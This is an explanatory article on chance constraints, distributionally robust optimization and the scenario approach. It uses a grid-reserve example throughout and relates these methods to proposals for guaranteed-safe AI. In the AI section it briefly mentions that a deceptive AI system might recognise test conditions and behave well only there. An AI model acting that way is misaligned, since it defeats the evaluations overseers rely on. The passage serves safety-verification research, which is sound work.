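# Chance-constrained and distributionally robust optimization, and what guaranteed-safe AI adds to them

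## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

Chance-constrained optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and allocate resources. It deals with decisions that people must make before they know the value of an uncertain quantity, and it sets a limit on the probability that each decision violates a requirement. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first problem of this kind to work by Abraham Charnes and colleagues in 1958. The method is now used much more widely. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, mention limits on the chance that a power company cannot meet peak demand, that a supplier runs out of stock, or that a communications network loses data packets.

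Distributionally robust optimization is closely related to chance-constrained optimization, but is meant for people who do not trust any single estimate of the probabilities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering it, also in 1958, in a study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

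In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems, too, should come with mathematical guarantees of safety, such as a bound on the probability that they cause harm. They call this family of proposals guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI). Such a bound looks similar in form to the older ones from chance-constrained and distributionally robust optimization. Judging how similar they are first requires stating exactly what an older bound means.

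### Decision, constraint and risk level

Suppose an electricity grid operator has to buy reserve (generating capacity kept ready in case supply falls short) for the next hour. The *decision* is r, the megawatts of reserve to buy. The *uncertain quantity* is the shortfall ξ (xi), which is demand in that hour minus scheduled supply, so a negative value means a surplus. The shortfall has mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW. The *constraint* is that the reserve covers the shortfall, ξ ≤ r. Reserve costs money, so the operator wants to buy no more than necessary.

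As little as will do for what, though? If the shortfall has no firm ceiling, no purchase covers every case, and even with a ceiling the operator would pay all year for capacity that almost never runs. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give this as the general motive for chance constraints: a decision that has to work in every possible outcome is often far too cautious. So the operator accepts a small *risk level*, written ε, here 1%. The problem is then:

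choose the smallest r such that P(ξ ≤ r) ≥ 0.99.

The general version replaces r with a decision x, which may be a list of thousands of numbers, and writes the constraint as f(x, ξ) ≤ 0, where a positive f means a breach. For the reserve, f is simply ξ − r. The *violation probability* of a decision is V(x) = P(f(x, ξ) > 0), the probability that it breaks its constraint when ξ takes its actual value. A *chance constraint* is the requirement V(x) ≤ ε. Where several requirements matter at once, f can stand for the worst of them, and ε then limits the probability that any one of them fails. (Terms vary between authors. Geng and Xie use "violation probability" for the limit ε as well as for V(x), and some of the control literature calls V(x) the "risk".)

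The operator's 1% limit applies to how often the shortfall exceeds the reserve, regardless of the amount. An hour in which it exceeds the reserve by 1 MW counts the same as one in which it exceeds it by 500 MW. If the operator repeats the purchase every hour and the shortfall behaves the same way throughout, 1% comes to about 88 hours a year. Whether that is tolerable is a policy decision, and the optimization uses the chosen limit as an input. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe allowed violation probabilities of 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision-makers.

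The P in the formula sometimes measures how often situations occur and sometimes only the relative importance a designer attaches to them, as Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) point out in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. In one of their examples, they design a compensator, a device that cancels noise, for a machine with uncertain characteristics. They draw those characteristics uniformly from a square of possible values and obtain a design that meets its performance limit on all but 1% of the square. That 1% is a share of the possibilities under a weighting the designers chose. It would be a failure rate only if the characteristics of real machines were distributed evenly over the square, which the example doesn't require.

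### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

If the operator has no formula for the shortfall and works from a record of past hours, the reserve r depends on which hours the record contains. A calm stretch yields a small r, whose true violation probability may be well above 1%, and the operator cannot tell this from the record. A guarantee based on data therefore needs another number, the *confidence parameter* β, which is an upper bound on the probability that the data are so unrepresentative that the stated guarantee is false. The full claim is "with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the decision has a violation probability of at most ε".

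Campi and colleagues describe β as the probability that the drawn samples fall in a "bad set". In the extreme case, every draw returns the same instance, which gives no information about the others.

*The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) gives numbers for both quantities in a simulated medical example. An invasive test measures how severe a disease is, and a cheap test gives a rough indication. The researchers want a rule that turns the cheap test's result into a range for the severity. They take 100 patients who have had both tests and fit the narrowest band of constant width, around a straight line, that contains all 100. A violation is a future patient who falls outside the band. Because the researchers simulated the patient population, they could compute any band's true violation probability exactly. They repeated the study 1,000 times with new patients, and the violation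 probability was below 11% every time. In theory, the probability of getting a band with a violation probability above 11% is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,300, so there was about a 46% chance that none of the 1,000 repetitions would produce one.

The 11% in this example is ε, and it is about patients. The 1 in 1,300 is β, and it is about studies.

If the data are representative, the next use fails with probability at most ε. The data are unrepresentative with probability at most β, and in that case the next use might be certain to fail. The overall chance of failure, over both the draw of the data and the next case, is therefore at most ε + β. This sum is perhaps all that matters for a decision that will be used only once. For a decision used repeatedly, it hides an important difference, because failures of the ε kind are scattered over the uses, whereas unrepresentative data leave every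 later use with a failure probability above ε. An operator whose record missed the bad hours might run at a violation probability of 5% all year, which is about 440 uncovered hours instead of 88.

Informal safety claims often give a number for ε but only a word such as "probably" for β. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, after which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so β is 0.37, which is poor. Three million miles without a failure would lower β to 5%, and 23 million would lower it to one in ten billion. But cutting the claimed failure rate tenfold at the same β takes ten times the miles.

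The same asymmetry holds when the data are also used to choose the decision. The compensator design above has three adjustable numbers, and Campi and colleagues needed 5,206 samples with ε at 1% and β at 10⁻¹⁰. By their formula, lowering only β, to 10⁻²⁰, would take about 9,800 samples, while lowering only ε, to 0.1%, would take about 52,000. They conclude that β has very little practical importance because it can be made effectively zero. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) likewise describes β as easy to tighten.

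β accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, so even a tiny β gives no protection against data from the wrong source. β is also a property of the procedure, calculated before looking at the data. It differs from the probability that the guarantee is false given the data actually observed, which requires a prior over the distributions that could have produced the data.

### Three states of knowledge

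The reserve problem, as stated, has no definite answer. The required reserve depends on how often large shortfalls occur, and this can vary widely between distributions with the same mean of 0 and standard deviation of 100 MW. How much reserve the operator should buy therefore depends on what else the operator knows. There are three possible situations, each with its own family of methods.

**The distribution is known.** The operator can write down the whole distribution, such as a bell curve. They can then calculate V(r) for any r without data, and there is no β. Classical chance-constrained programming belongs here, as does stochastic programming, which in its basic form looks for the decision with the lowest average cost. The calculation is easy for one uncertain quantity, but Geng and Xie note that with many, even checking whether a given decision satisfies its chance constraint can be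 intractable.

The more serious weakness is the premise that the probability distribution is known. Kuhn and colleagues call this unrealistic in many practical settings and add that optimization amplifies errors in the distribution. Among a great many candidate decisions, the one that looks best tends to be one whose risks the assumed distribution understates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and machine-learning researchers call a version of it overfitting.

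**Only samples are available.** Geng and Xie are blunt about the previous case: probability distributions are models that exist in the imagination, and "What exists in reality is data." Campi and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, put the point less metaphysically. There is a large gap, they write, between accepting that the uncertain quantity follows some distribution and assuming that one knows which. Their method, the scenario approach, needs only the weaker premise. It treats each recorded value as a *scenario* that the decision has to cope with, and picks the best decision that copes with all of them. (A neighbouring method, sample average approximation, lets the decision fail on a set fraction of the recorded values.)

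We can make guarantees about V(x) without knowing the distribution, as the medical example shows. The researchers reran the 1,000 studies with a different population, in which severity rose in a straight line with the cheap test, as the rule assumed. The bands were much narrower, but the theoretical spread of violation probabilities was exactly the same, so the figures of 11% and 1 in 1,300 still applied. A poor guess about the shape of the relationship had made the bands less precise without weakening the guarantee.

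The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the next case comes from it too. Hours on a grid may not meet this assumption, since a storm can last for several of them. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is limiting and suggest, among other remedies, using forecast errors instead of raw observations, because errors at different times are often only weakly correlated. If the grid operator schedules supply to follow the demand forecast, the shortfall is already largely a forecast error. Campi and colleagues also accept that the data may be identically distributed only approximately, over short periods or once seasonal trends are removed.

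**The distribution may differ from the one that produced the data.** Suppose several large solar farms join the grid, or a heatwave arrives unlike any in the record. The operator's data then describe a distribution that no longer applies, and neither more records from the old grid nor a smaller β would help. Distributionally robust optimization addresses this problem, called *distribution shift*, by requiring the constraint to hold with probability 1 − ε under every distribution in a chosen family, called an ambiguity set. Geng and Xie observe that an ordinary chance constraint is the special case in which the family has a single member.

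Kuhn and colleagues connect the idea to an old distinction in economics between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose whether to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the known urn, even when the unknown one may offer equal or better odds. A decision-maker who plans for the worst distribution in a family behaves in much the same way.

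The difficulty lies in choosing the family. In much of the statistical theory that Kuhn and colleagues survey, the true distribution does not change, the data estimate it imperfectly, and the ambiguity set can shrink as data accumulate. They leave aside guarantees for a change of distribution as a separate topic. An ambiguity set sized for estimation error may therefore be much too small for a real shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares bounds on the error of two methods under such a shift. If one knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the bounds favour distributionally robust optimization, because the ambiguity set can be sized to match the shift. If one knows the direction but has only a poor idea of the size, the bounds can favour robust satisficing, which sets a performance target and looks for the decision whose performance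 degrades most slowly as conditions move away from the data. Simulations largely agreed with the bounds. Both methods require information about the shift that the old data do not contain.

### The proposal for AI

Guaranteed-safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and it may return a set of distributions where a single one would overstate what anyone knows. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and its result may be a proof that the system always complies or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because they think tests alone cannot support strong claims. The record of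 the million-mile car becomes weaker evidence if human drivers get used to such cars and start to behave more aggressively around them, and a deceptive AI system might recognise test conditions and behave well only there. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backs one programme in this family with £59m, and its *Safeguarded AI* page gives the current aim as fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems.

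Much of this will be familiar to readers from operations research. The specification resembles a constraint, the upper bound resembles ε, and a world model that returns a set of distributions resembles an ambiguity set. The AI system's output takes the place of the grid operator's r. But there is no record of past hours for an AI system acting in circumstances it helped create. One also has to ask whether the AI system is trying to pass an inspection, a question that doesn't arise for the grid operator's reserve. Does the guaranteed-safe bound on the probability of harm add anything to chance constraints, scenarios and ambiguity sets, and if so, which parts of it do?

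## Chance constraints when the distribution is known

Charnes and his colleagues wrote their 1958 paper about planning for heating oil. Charnes and Cooper then set out the method for plans that unfold over time and must respond to events in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they asked when a planner can replace a problem that has chance constraints with one that contains no random quantities, which they called a deterministic equivalent. If the equivalent is simple enough, ordinary optimization software can solve it.

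The swap requires a distribution. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) lists prior beliefs, expert opinion and the errors of past predictions as possible sources. Suppose the grid operator knows that the shortfall follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW.

### The bell-curve case

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. A reserve of r megawatts covers the shortfall with probability Φ(r/100), and the operator needs this to be at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the smallest sufficient reserve is 2.33 × 100 = 233 MW.

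The same steps work for many decisions at once, as long as they enter the constraint linearly. Suppose the decisions x₁, …, xₙ multiply uncertain quantities ξ₁, …, ξₙ that are jointly Gaussian, and the total must stay below a limit b:

P(ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε.

For any fixed decision the sum is itself Gaussian. Its mean m(x) is the same weighted sum of the individual means, and its standard deviation s(x) follows from the variances and correlations. The probability on the left is therefore Φ((b − m(x)) / s(x)), and the constraint becomes

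m(x) + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) · s(x) ≤ b.

In words, the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations must stay within the limit. *Two applications of SAA* derives the formula for an investor who divides money among shares and wants the return to reach a target with high probability. Spreading the money helps because it lowers s(x).

The formula also shows how much more power a stricter risk level requires. The operator needs 164 MW at ε = 5%, 233 MW at 1%, 309 MW at 0.1% and 372 MW at 0.01%. A tenfold cut in risk adds relatively few megawatts only because large deviations are so rare under a bell curve. A distribution with fatter tails could require a far larger increase.

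### Several requirements at once

The constraints so far have been *individual* chance constraints, which cover a single requirement. A *joint* chance constraint covers several together:

P(f₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0 and … and fₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

If ten regions each set their reserve so that they run short in at most 1% of hours, at least one region may be short in as many as 10% of hours. An operator who wants all ten covered in 99% of hours needs a joint constraint, and whether it holds depends on how often regional shortfalls coincide. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) is an early treatment that gives deterministic equivalents under certain restrictions.

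A common shortcut uses Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one requirement fails by the sum of their separate failure probabilities. The operator can therefore give each of the ten regions a limit of 0.1% and solve ten separate problems. The probability that at least one region fails is then at most 1%, however the shortfalls are related. With the same bell curve in each region, each needs 309 MW.

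How much of that is wasted depends on how often the regions fail together. If the regions are independent, the exact answer is 308.9 MW per region, so the shortcut adds almost no unnecessary reserve. But if one weather system drives all ten shortfalls together, 233 MW per region is enough. The operator has then bought about 760 MW too much in total, and the actual violation probability is 0.1%.

Dividing the risk evenly can also be wasteful. *Two applications of SAA* includes a small problem with an exact solution, in which a farmer buys two fertilizers at the same price per kilogram and needs enough of nutrients A and B. The first fertilizer's content of each nutrient is uncertain. Meeting both requirements with certainty takes 7 kg of fertilizer in total. Accepting a 5% chance that at least one nutrient falls short reduces this to 6.45 kg, and the best plan allocates the entire 5% to nutrient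 A. Allowing 2.5% for each nutrient would take 6.69 kg, which gives up almost half the saving. Letting the optimization choose the division would be preferable, but Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that this destroys the structure that makes their approximations solvable. They suggest equal shares as the simplest alternative.

### Why the general problem is hard

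That structure is convexity. A set of decisions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two decisions in it. When the set of permitted decisions and the cost function are both convex, a decision that no small change can improve is the best overall, so an algorithm can make small improvements until none remain. The Gaussian constraint permits a convex set of decisions for ε up to 1/2.

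The set of decisions that satisfy a chance constraint is often not convex. Suppose an operator keeps reserve in the north and in the south, with no line between them. Without reserve, there is no shortfall in 98% of hours, the north alone is short by 100 MW in 1%, and the south alone is short by 100 MW in the remaining 1%. With ε at 1%, the operator may leave one of the two bad cases uncovered, so it can hold 100 MW in either region and nothing in the other. The average of these two plans, 50 MW in each region, covers neither case and violates the constraint because it fails in 2% of hours.

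If southern reserve costs more, an algorithm that starts with 100 MW in the south will stay there, because every small change either raises the cost or breaks the limit. Two options are easy to compare by hand, but with 1,000 equally likely cases and a plan that may fail in 10 of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those 10.

András Prékopa identified a large family of distributions that avoid this problem, the log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. The bell curve and the uniform distribution on a box are both log-concave. If the uncertain quantities are the amounts to cover, as in the reserve problem, and their joint distribution is log-concave, then the permitted decisions form a convex set, even for a joint constraint. The distribution in the north–south example is not log-concave because its probability is split into separate lumps.

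Checking whether a decision satisfies a chance constraint can be hard even when the set of permitted decisions is convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Leonid Khachiyan about a single linear inequality whose coefficients are uniform on a box. The permitted set is convex for ε below 1/2, yet no algorithm can compute the violation probability to high accuracy in a reasonable time as the dimension grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Simulation gives rougher estimates, but it needs many samples when the probability is small. Estimating a violation probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10,000 simulated cases, while one of 1 in 100,000 takes about 10 million, and the optimizer needs such an estimate for every decision it considers. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, remarks that levels of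 10⁻⁵ or less are of no interest in finance but necessary in engineering. He considers the Gaussian case essentially the only general one that avoids both nonconvexity and the difficulty of computing the violation probability.

### A limit on a quantile

Most remedies start from another way of writing the constraint. Treat L = f(x, ξ) as a loss. The *Value-at-Risk* (VaR) of L at level ε is the smallest number t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε. It is a quantile, the loss level exceeded with probability ε when the distribution is continuous. A decision satisfies the chance constraint exactly when

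VaR(f(x, ξ)) ≤ 0.

In the reserve problem, the VaR of the shortfall at 1% is 233 MW, so the constraint requires the operator to buy at least that much reserve. Every chance constraint is a VaR limit in this sense. Bank regulators later adopted the same kind of measure for trading losses.

A quantile does not measure how large the shortfalls beyond it are. Under the bell curve, the shortfall averages about 340 MW in the worst 0.1% of hours. If the failure of a large power station raised it to 2,000 MW in those hours, the VaR would still be 233 MW, and the operator's reserve would still satisfy the 1% limit.

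*Conditional Value-at-Risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst ε fraction of cases, does respond. For the original bell curve it is 267 MW, and with the power station it rises to 433 MW. A convenient formula for it is

CVaR(L) = the minimum over τ of { τ + E[max(L − τ, 0)] / ε },

where E denotes the average over the distribution and the VaR is a value of τ that attains the minimum.

### Safe approximations

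The average of the worst cases is never smaller than the threshold at which they begin, so CVaR(f(x, ξ)) ≤ 0 guarantees that the chance constraint holds. This condition is also convex whenever f is convex in the decision x. It is called a *safe approximation* because every decision it allows satisfies the chance constraint, although it may exclude other decisions that do too.

The CVaR condition rejects some good decisions because it limits an upper bound on the violation probability. The violation probability is the average of a step function, which is 0 when the constraint L ≤ 0 holds and 1 when it fails. Because the step function is not convex, Nemirovski and Shapiro bound it from above with a convex function, the ramp max(0, 1 + L/t) for some positive t. If the average of the ramp is at most ε, so is the violation probability, but the converse can fail. Choosing the best t gives the CVaR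 condition, and no other convex function yields a less conservative condition by this construction.

For the reserve problem, the best t is 34 MW. An hour in which the shortfall is less than 34 MW below the reserve then counts as a fraction of a violation, and one in which it exceeds the reserve by 34 MW counts as two. The operator has to buy 267 MW, and the actual violation probability is about 0.4% instead of 1%. With the faulty power station, the operator has to buy 433 MW, which is far too little to cover the 2,000 MW failure but lowers the violation probability to 0.1%. The extra reserve isn't necessarily wasted, because an operator who cares about the size of shortfalls may prefer the CVaR limit to the chance constraint it was meant to approximate.

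CVaR has a practical drawback. Nemirovski notes that for continuous distributions in many dimensions there is usually no formula for it, and that simulation becomes impractical when ε is very small. He and Shapiro therefore also tried the exponential function e^(L/t) in place of the ramp. It lies further above the step, so it is more conservative, but it has one great convenience: if the uncertain quantities are independent, the average of a product of exponentials is the product of their averages. For a loss of the form f₀(x) + ξ₁f₁(x) + … + ξ_d f_d(x), the condition becomes

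f₀(x) + t · [Λ₁(f₁(x)/t) + … + Λ_d(f_d(x)/t)] + t · ln(1/ε) ≤ 0 for some t > 0,

where Λⱼ(s) = ln E[e^(sξⱼ)] depends on one uncertain quantity at a time. They call this the Bernstein approximation, after the mathematician whose inequalities use the same idea.

For the reserve problem it gives 100 × √(2 ln 100), or 303 MW, with an actual violation probability of about 0.12%. This is more than the 233 MW from the Gaussian formula, but the method needs much less information. If the shortfall is the sum of 100 independent forecast errors, each with mean zero and always within 10 MW of zero, then 303 MW is enough for a 1% risk level whatever the shapes of their distributions. Covering every possible case would take 1,000 MW. A risk level of one in a million takes 526 MW, which can be calculated without simulation.

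The method assumes that the errors are independent, which Nemirovski calls its real bottleneck. If one mistake in the weather forecast pushes all 100 errors the same way, the shortfall could be 1,000 MW half the time. The usual fix is to model the common causes explicitly and treat them as the independent quantities.

Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the Bernstein approximation on a portfolio of cash and 64 risky assets whose returns shared eight common factors. They divided one dollar among them to maximize the profit level that the portfolio would miss with probability at most 5%. If the profit had been required to be certain, the whole dollar would have stayed in cash and earned nothing. The Bernstein solution gave a profit level of 5.9 cents, against an upper bound of 8.0 cents for the true optimum, and missed that level in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. They then solved the approximation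 as though the permitted risk were 30% and checked the result by simulation. This raised the profit level to 6.9 cents, with misses in 4.3% of cases. Because the guarantee now depends on a simulation, it comes with a confidence parameter β, here 0.001.

### Sampling with permitted failures

Sample average approximation replaces the distribution with N scenarios and lets the decision fail on a fraction γ of them. Each scenario i gets a binary variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the decision may fail there and 0 if it may not:

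f(x, ξᵢ) ≤ M · zᵢ for every i, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ γN.

M is a constant large enough that the requirement has no effect when zᵢ = 1. This formulation handles joint constraints and awkward distributions without special treatment, and doesn't add the deliberate conservatism of the safe approximations.

Setting γ equal to ε, the obvious choice, tends to fail. In *Two applications of SAA*, a portfolio of ten US shares had to reach its target return with probability 90%. With samples of 30 to 200 scenarios and γ at 10%, almost every solution broke the true constraint. The optimizer uses up the whole allowance on the sample, and because of the optimizer's curse, the chosen portfolio violates the constraint more often under the true distribution than on the sample. With γ at zero, larger samples gave acceptable but needlessly cautious portfolios. The best results came from γ = ε/2, a rule of thumb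 that also worked for the fertilizer problem, though no theorem supports it.

The binary variables bring back the combinatorial problem of choosing which scenarios may violate the constraint. Solvers first allow fractional values of zᵢ to get a bound on the best possible cost, then use that bound to rule out combinations. A large M makes the bound nearly useless. For example, if M is 1,000 MW and 10 of 1,000 scenarios may fail, setting every zᵢ to 0.01 stays within that limit but allows a 10 MW violation in every scenario.

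### What current methods can solve

Much recent work adds *cutting planes*, inequalities that exclude fractional answers without excluding any genuine one. *An Intersection Cutting Plane Algorithm for Chance-Constrained Programs with Finite Support* (Pathy and Rahimian, 2026) tests them on a network of 50 manufacturers and 100 retailers in which all retailers' demands had to be met jointly. With 6,000 scenarios, the paper's best method took 12 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the variant, while the plain formulation with M did not finish in two hours.

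How large a problem a solver can handle depends heavily on the type of problem. In *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach*, Li, Jiang and Jiang (2026) built portfolios from the daily returns of S&P 500 shares, with ε at 5%. A commercial solver found the provably best portfolio for 100 shares and 300 scenarios in about three and a half minutes. For 400 shares and 1,200 scenarios, it still had a gap of 10.6% between its best solution and its bound after ten minutes. Their own method found a marginally better portfolio in about two seconds but did not prove it was the best. The CVaR approximation was also quick, but its portfolios met the target in practically every scenario when only 95% was required, and their objective was about 13% worse. On a shipping problem, it sometimes found no solution when other methods did.

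"Provably best" refers to the scenarios in the model. If they are the entire distribution, as Pathy and Rahimian assume, nothing more is needed. If they are a sample, the solution may still break the real constraint. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, measured how often this happens by checking solutions on a million fresh scenarios. In their largest selection problem, the task is to choose the most profitable subset of 100 items while keeping within ten uncertain capacity limits jointly. The results for ε = 1%, over 20 instances, were:

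| Method | Instances that met the 1% limit | Average profit lost when it did | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation, 1,000 scenarios | 0% | – | 1 hour (time limit) |
| CVaR, 1,000 scenarios | 35% | 0.89% | 156 s |
| Gaussian formula with Boole's inequality | 100% | 2.05% | 111 s |
| New method, certified version | 100% | 0.27% | 129 s |

Losses are relative to the best valid solution found by any method, and times are averages over three risk levels. CVaR is safe only when computed from the true distribution, and it failed in most instances when estimated from 1,000 scenarios. In this test, the Gaussian formula is exact for each individual capacity limit, so its loss comes from splitting the joint constraint. The same random variations affect all ten limits, so failures overlap.

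The new method first collects 1,000 candidate decisions by solving many small problems, each built around one scenario with an adjustable safety margin. It then tests every candidate on a million scenarios not used in the search. The analysis uses Boole's inequality again, this time across the candidates, to show that with probability at least 95%, none has a true violation probability more than 0.22 percentage points above its observed rate. A candidate that fails on at most 0.78% of the test scenarios therefore meets the 1% limit at a β of 5%.

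A million test scenarios are easy to produce when the distribution is known and a computer can sample from it. With fewer scenarios, the margin grows quickly. For the 8,760 hours in a one-year record, the same formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points. This is more than the operator's whole 1% allowance, so even a reserve that covered every recorded hour would not pass.

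## The scenario approach: guarantees from sampled data

A year of hourly records was too short for the grid operator to certify a reserve by testing a thousand candidate decisions. With the scenario approach, 1,375 recorded hours are enough, provided they are far enough apart to be independent. This smaller sample is enough because only a few of the scenarios in an optimization problem determine its answer, no matter how many are included.

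One draws N independent scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N, from a computer model or from records, and finds the decision x that minimizes the objective while satisfying f(x, ξᵢ) ≤ 0 for every scenario. This is sample average approximation with no permitted failures. It needs no binary variables, and the problem stays convex if f is convex in x. f can depend on the scenario in any way, so a scenario can be a very complicated object. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) mentions work on predicting the effect of a defibrillator shock, in which each scenario is one patient's heart trace.

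### The scenario theorem

The chosen decision works in all N sampled cases, but it may fail in new ones. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), proved a limit on how often, for every convex problem with d decision variables. If x* is the solution, then

P(V(x*) > ε) ≤ Σ (i from 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where the probability on the left is over the draw of the scenarios and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the confidence parameter β. It equals the chance that an event of probability ε occurs fewer than d times in N independent trials.

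The formula does not depend on the distribution of ξ. The band in the simulated medical study has three adjustable numbers, so d = 3, and with N = 100 and ε = 0.11 the formula gives the β of about 1 in 1,300.

In practice a designer fixes ε and β and looks for a sufficient N. Campi and colleagues give a convenient rule:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With ten decision variables and β = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 4,760 scenarios at ε = 1%. Solving the original formula numerically lowers the number to about 3,260. Reducing β adds few scenarios because N depends on β only through a logarithm, but N is inversely proportional to ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁶ the same problem needs about 48 million scenarios.

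Large plans can require many scenarios because the number needed grows with d. A thousand decision variables would take about 203,000 scenarios at ε = 1%. *On the sample size of random convex programs with structured dependence* (Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues, 2016) shows that a smaller number can replace d when the constraint has certain structures, which reduces the computation and makes the result less conservative.

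### Support constraints and the proof

A *support constraint* is a scenario whose removal would change the solution. In the reserve problem, only the largest shortfall is a support constraint. With two decision variables, the permitted decisions form a region of the plane, and the cheapest decision is typically at a corner where two constraints meet. Removing any other constraint doesn't change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints.

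The core of the proof deals with problems that always have exactly d. Take any d of the N scenarios, solve the problem with those alone, and let α be the violation probability of the result. These d scenarios support the full problem exactly when the other N − d all satisfy the constraint too, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). The value of α is itself random, and its distribution seems to depend on everything the planner doesn't know. But exactly one group of d scenarios supports the solution, and all C(N, d) groups are equally likely to be the one. Therefore

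C(N, d) · E[(1 − α)^(N−d)] = 1.

The same equation has to hold for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution satisfies all these equations at once, namely P(α ≤ t) = tᵈ. The unknown distribution of ξ has dropped out. The probability that the full solution has V > ε is then

C(N, d) · ∫ (from ε to 1) (1 − α)^(N−d) · d · α^(d−1) dα,

and repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem.

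The bound is exact for such problems, which Campi and Garatti call *fully supported*. One example is fitting the narrowest band around a straight line. Finding the smallest disk that contains a set of points also has three variables, but two points far apart can determine the disk on their own, so its violation probability tends to be lower than the formula gives. To cover problems like this, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball around it and enlarge the ball until it touches d constraints. The ball violates constraints at least as often as its centre does, so the formula is still a valid upper bound.

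### How cautious the answer is

For the reserve problem, d = 1 and the theorem's condition reduces to 0.99^N ≤ 10⁻⁶. The smallest such N is 1,375, and r is the largest shortfall recorded in those 1,375 hours. The guarantee fails only if none of those hours belongs to the worst 1%.

On average, this reserve is far safer than the operator asked for. The next hour's shortfall is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,376 shortfalls, so it exceeds all the others with probability 1/1,376, or 0.07%. If the shortfall follows the earlier bell curve, the operator will typically buy about 330 MW when 233 MW would be enough.

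The small β causes this. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) explains that a high level of confidence requires many scenarios, and a decision that must satisfy them all ends up with a violation probability well below the limit. The effect is weaker in problems with more variables. With ten variables and 3,260 scenarios, the average violation probability is at most 10/3,261, or about 0.3%, because one freak hour has less influence when ten hours determine the answer.

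### Discarding scenarios

An operator with a longer record can afford to ignore the worst of it. Campi and Garatti, in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2011), proved that after removing k of the N scenarios, the solution meets the risk level with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ (i from 0 to k + d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The planner can use any rule to choose which scenarios to remove, as long as the final decision violates all of the removed ones. If the 8,760 hours of a year were independent, the grid operator could drop the 46 worst and buy enough reserve to cover the 47th largest shortfall, while keeping ε at 1% and β at 10⁻⁶. Under the bell curve, the operator would buy about 255 MW, much closer to the ideal 233 MW.

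In their own example, they fit the narrowest band that follows a cubic curve around 2,000 random points, then remove points one at a time to narrow it.

| Points removed | Width of band | Share of points outside | Guaranteed limit on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 4.5% | 9.7% |

The first ten removals narrow the band by more than a quarter, and the last forty narrow it by less than a point in absolute width. A designer can choose a row after seeing the whole table, but has to add up the β of every row computed. Campi and Garatti gave each of their ten rows a β of 10⁻¹⁰, so the total is only 10⁻⁹.

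The factor C(k + d − 1, k) is 1 for the reserve, but with five variables and 90 removals it is about 3 million, which makes the limit looser than it might be. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, eliminate the factor for a scheme in which the planner repeatedly solves the problem and removes a batch of d scenarios, including the ones that determine the solution. By their formula, removing 90 of 2,000 scenarios this way gives a limit of about 8.4% instead of 9.7%.

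Cannon removes the factor in another way, by separating the choice of a solution from its testing. The planner solves the problem using a random subset of the scenarios, then counts how many of the remaining ones the solution violates. Because the planner didn't pick the violated scenarios to improve the objective, the bound doesn't have to account for that selection. The planner repeats this with new subsets until a solution violates about the right number of scenarios. This gives a violation probability close to the target, but requires solving several problems.

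### Judging the risk after solving

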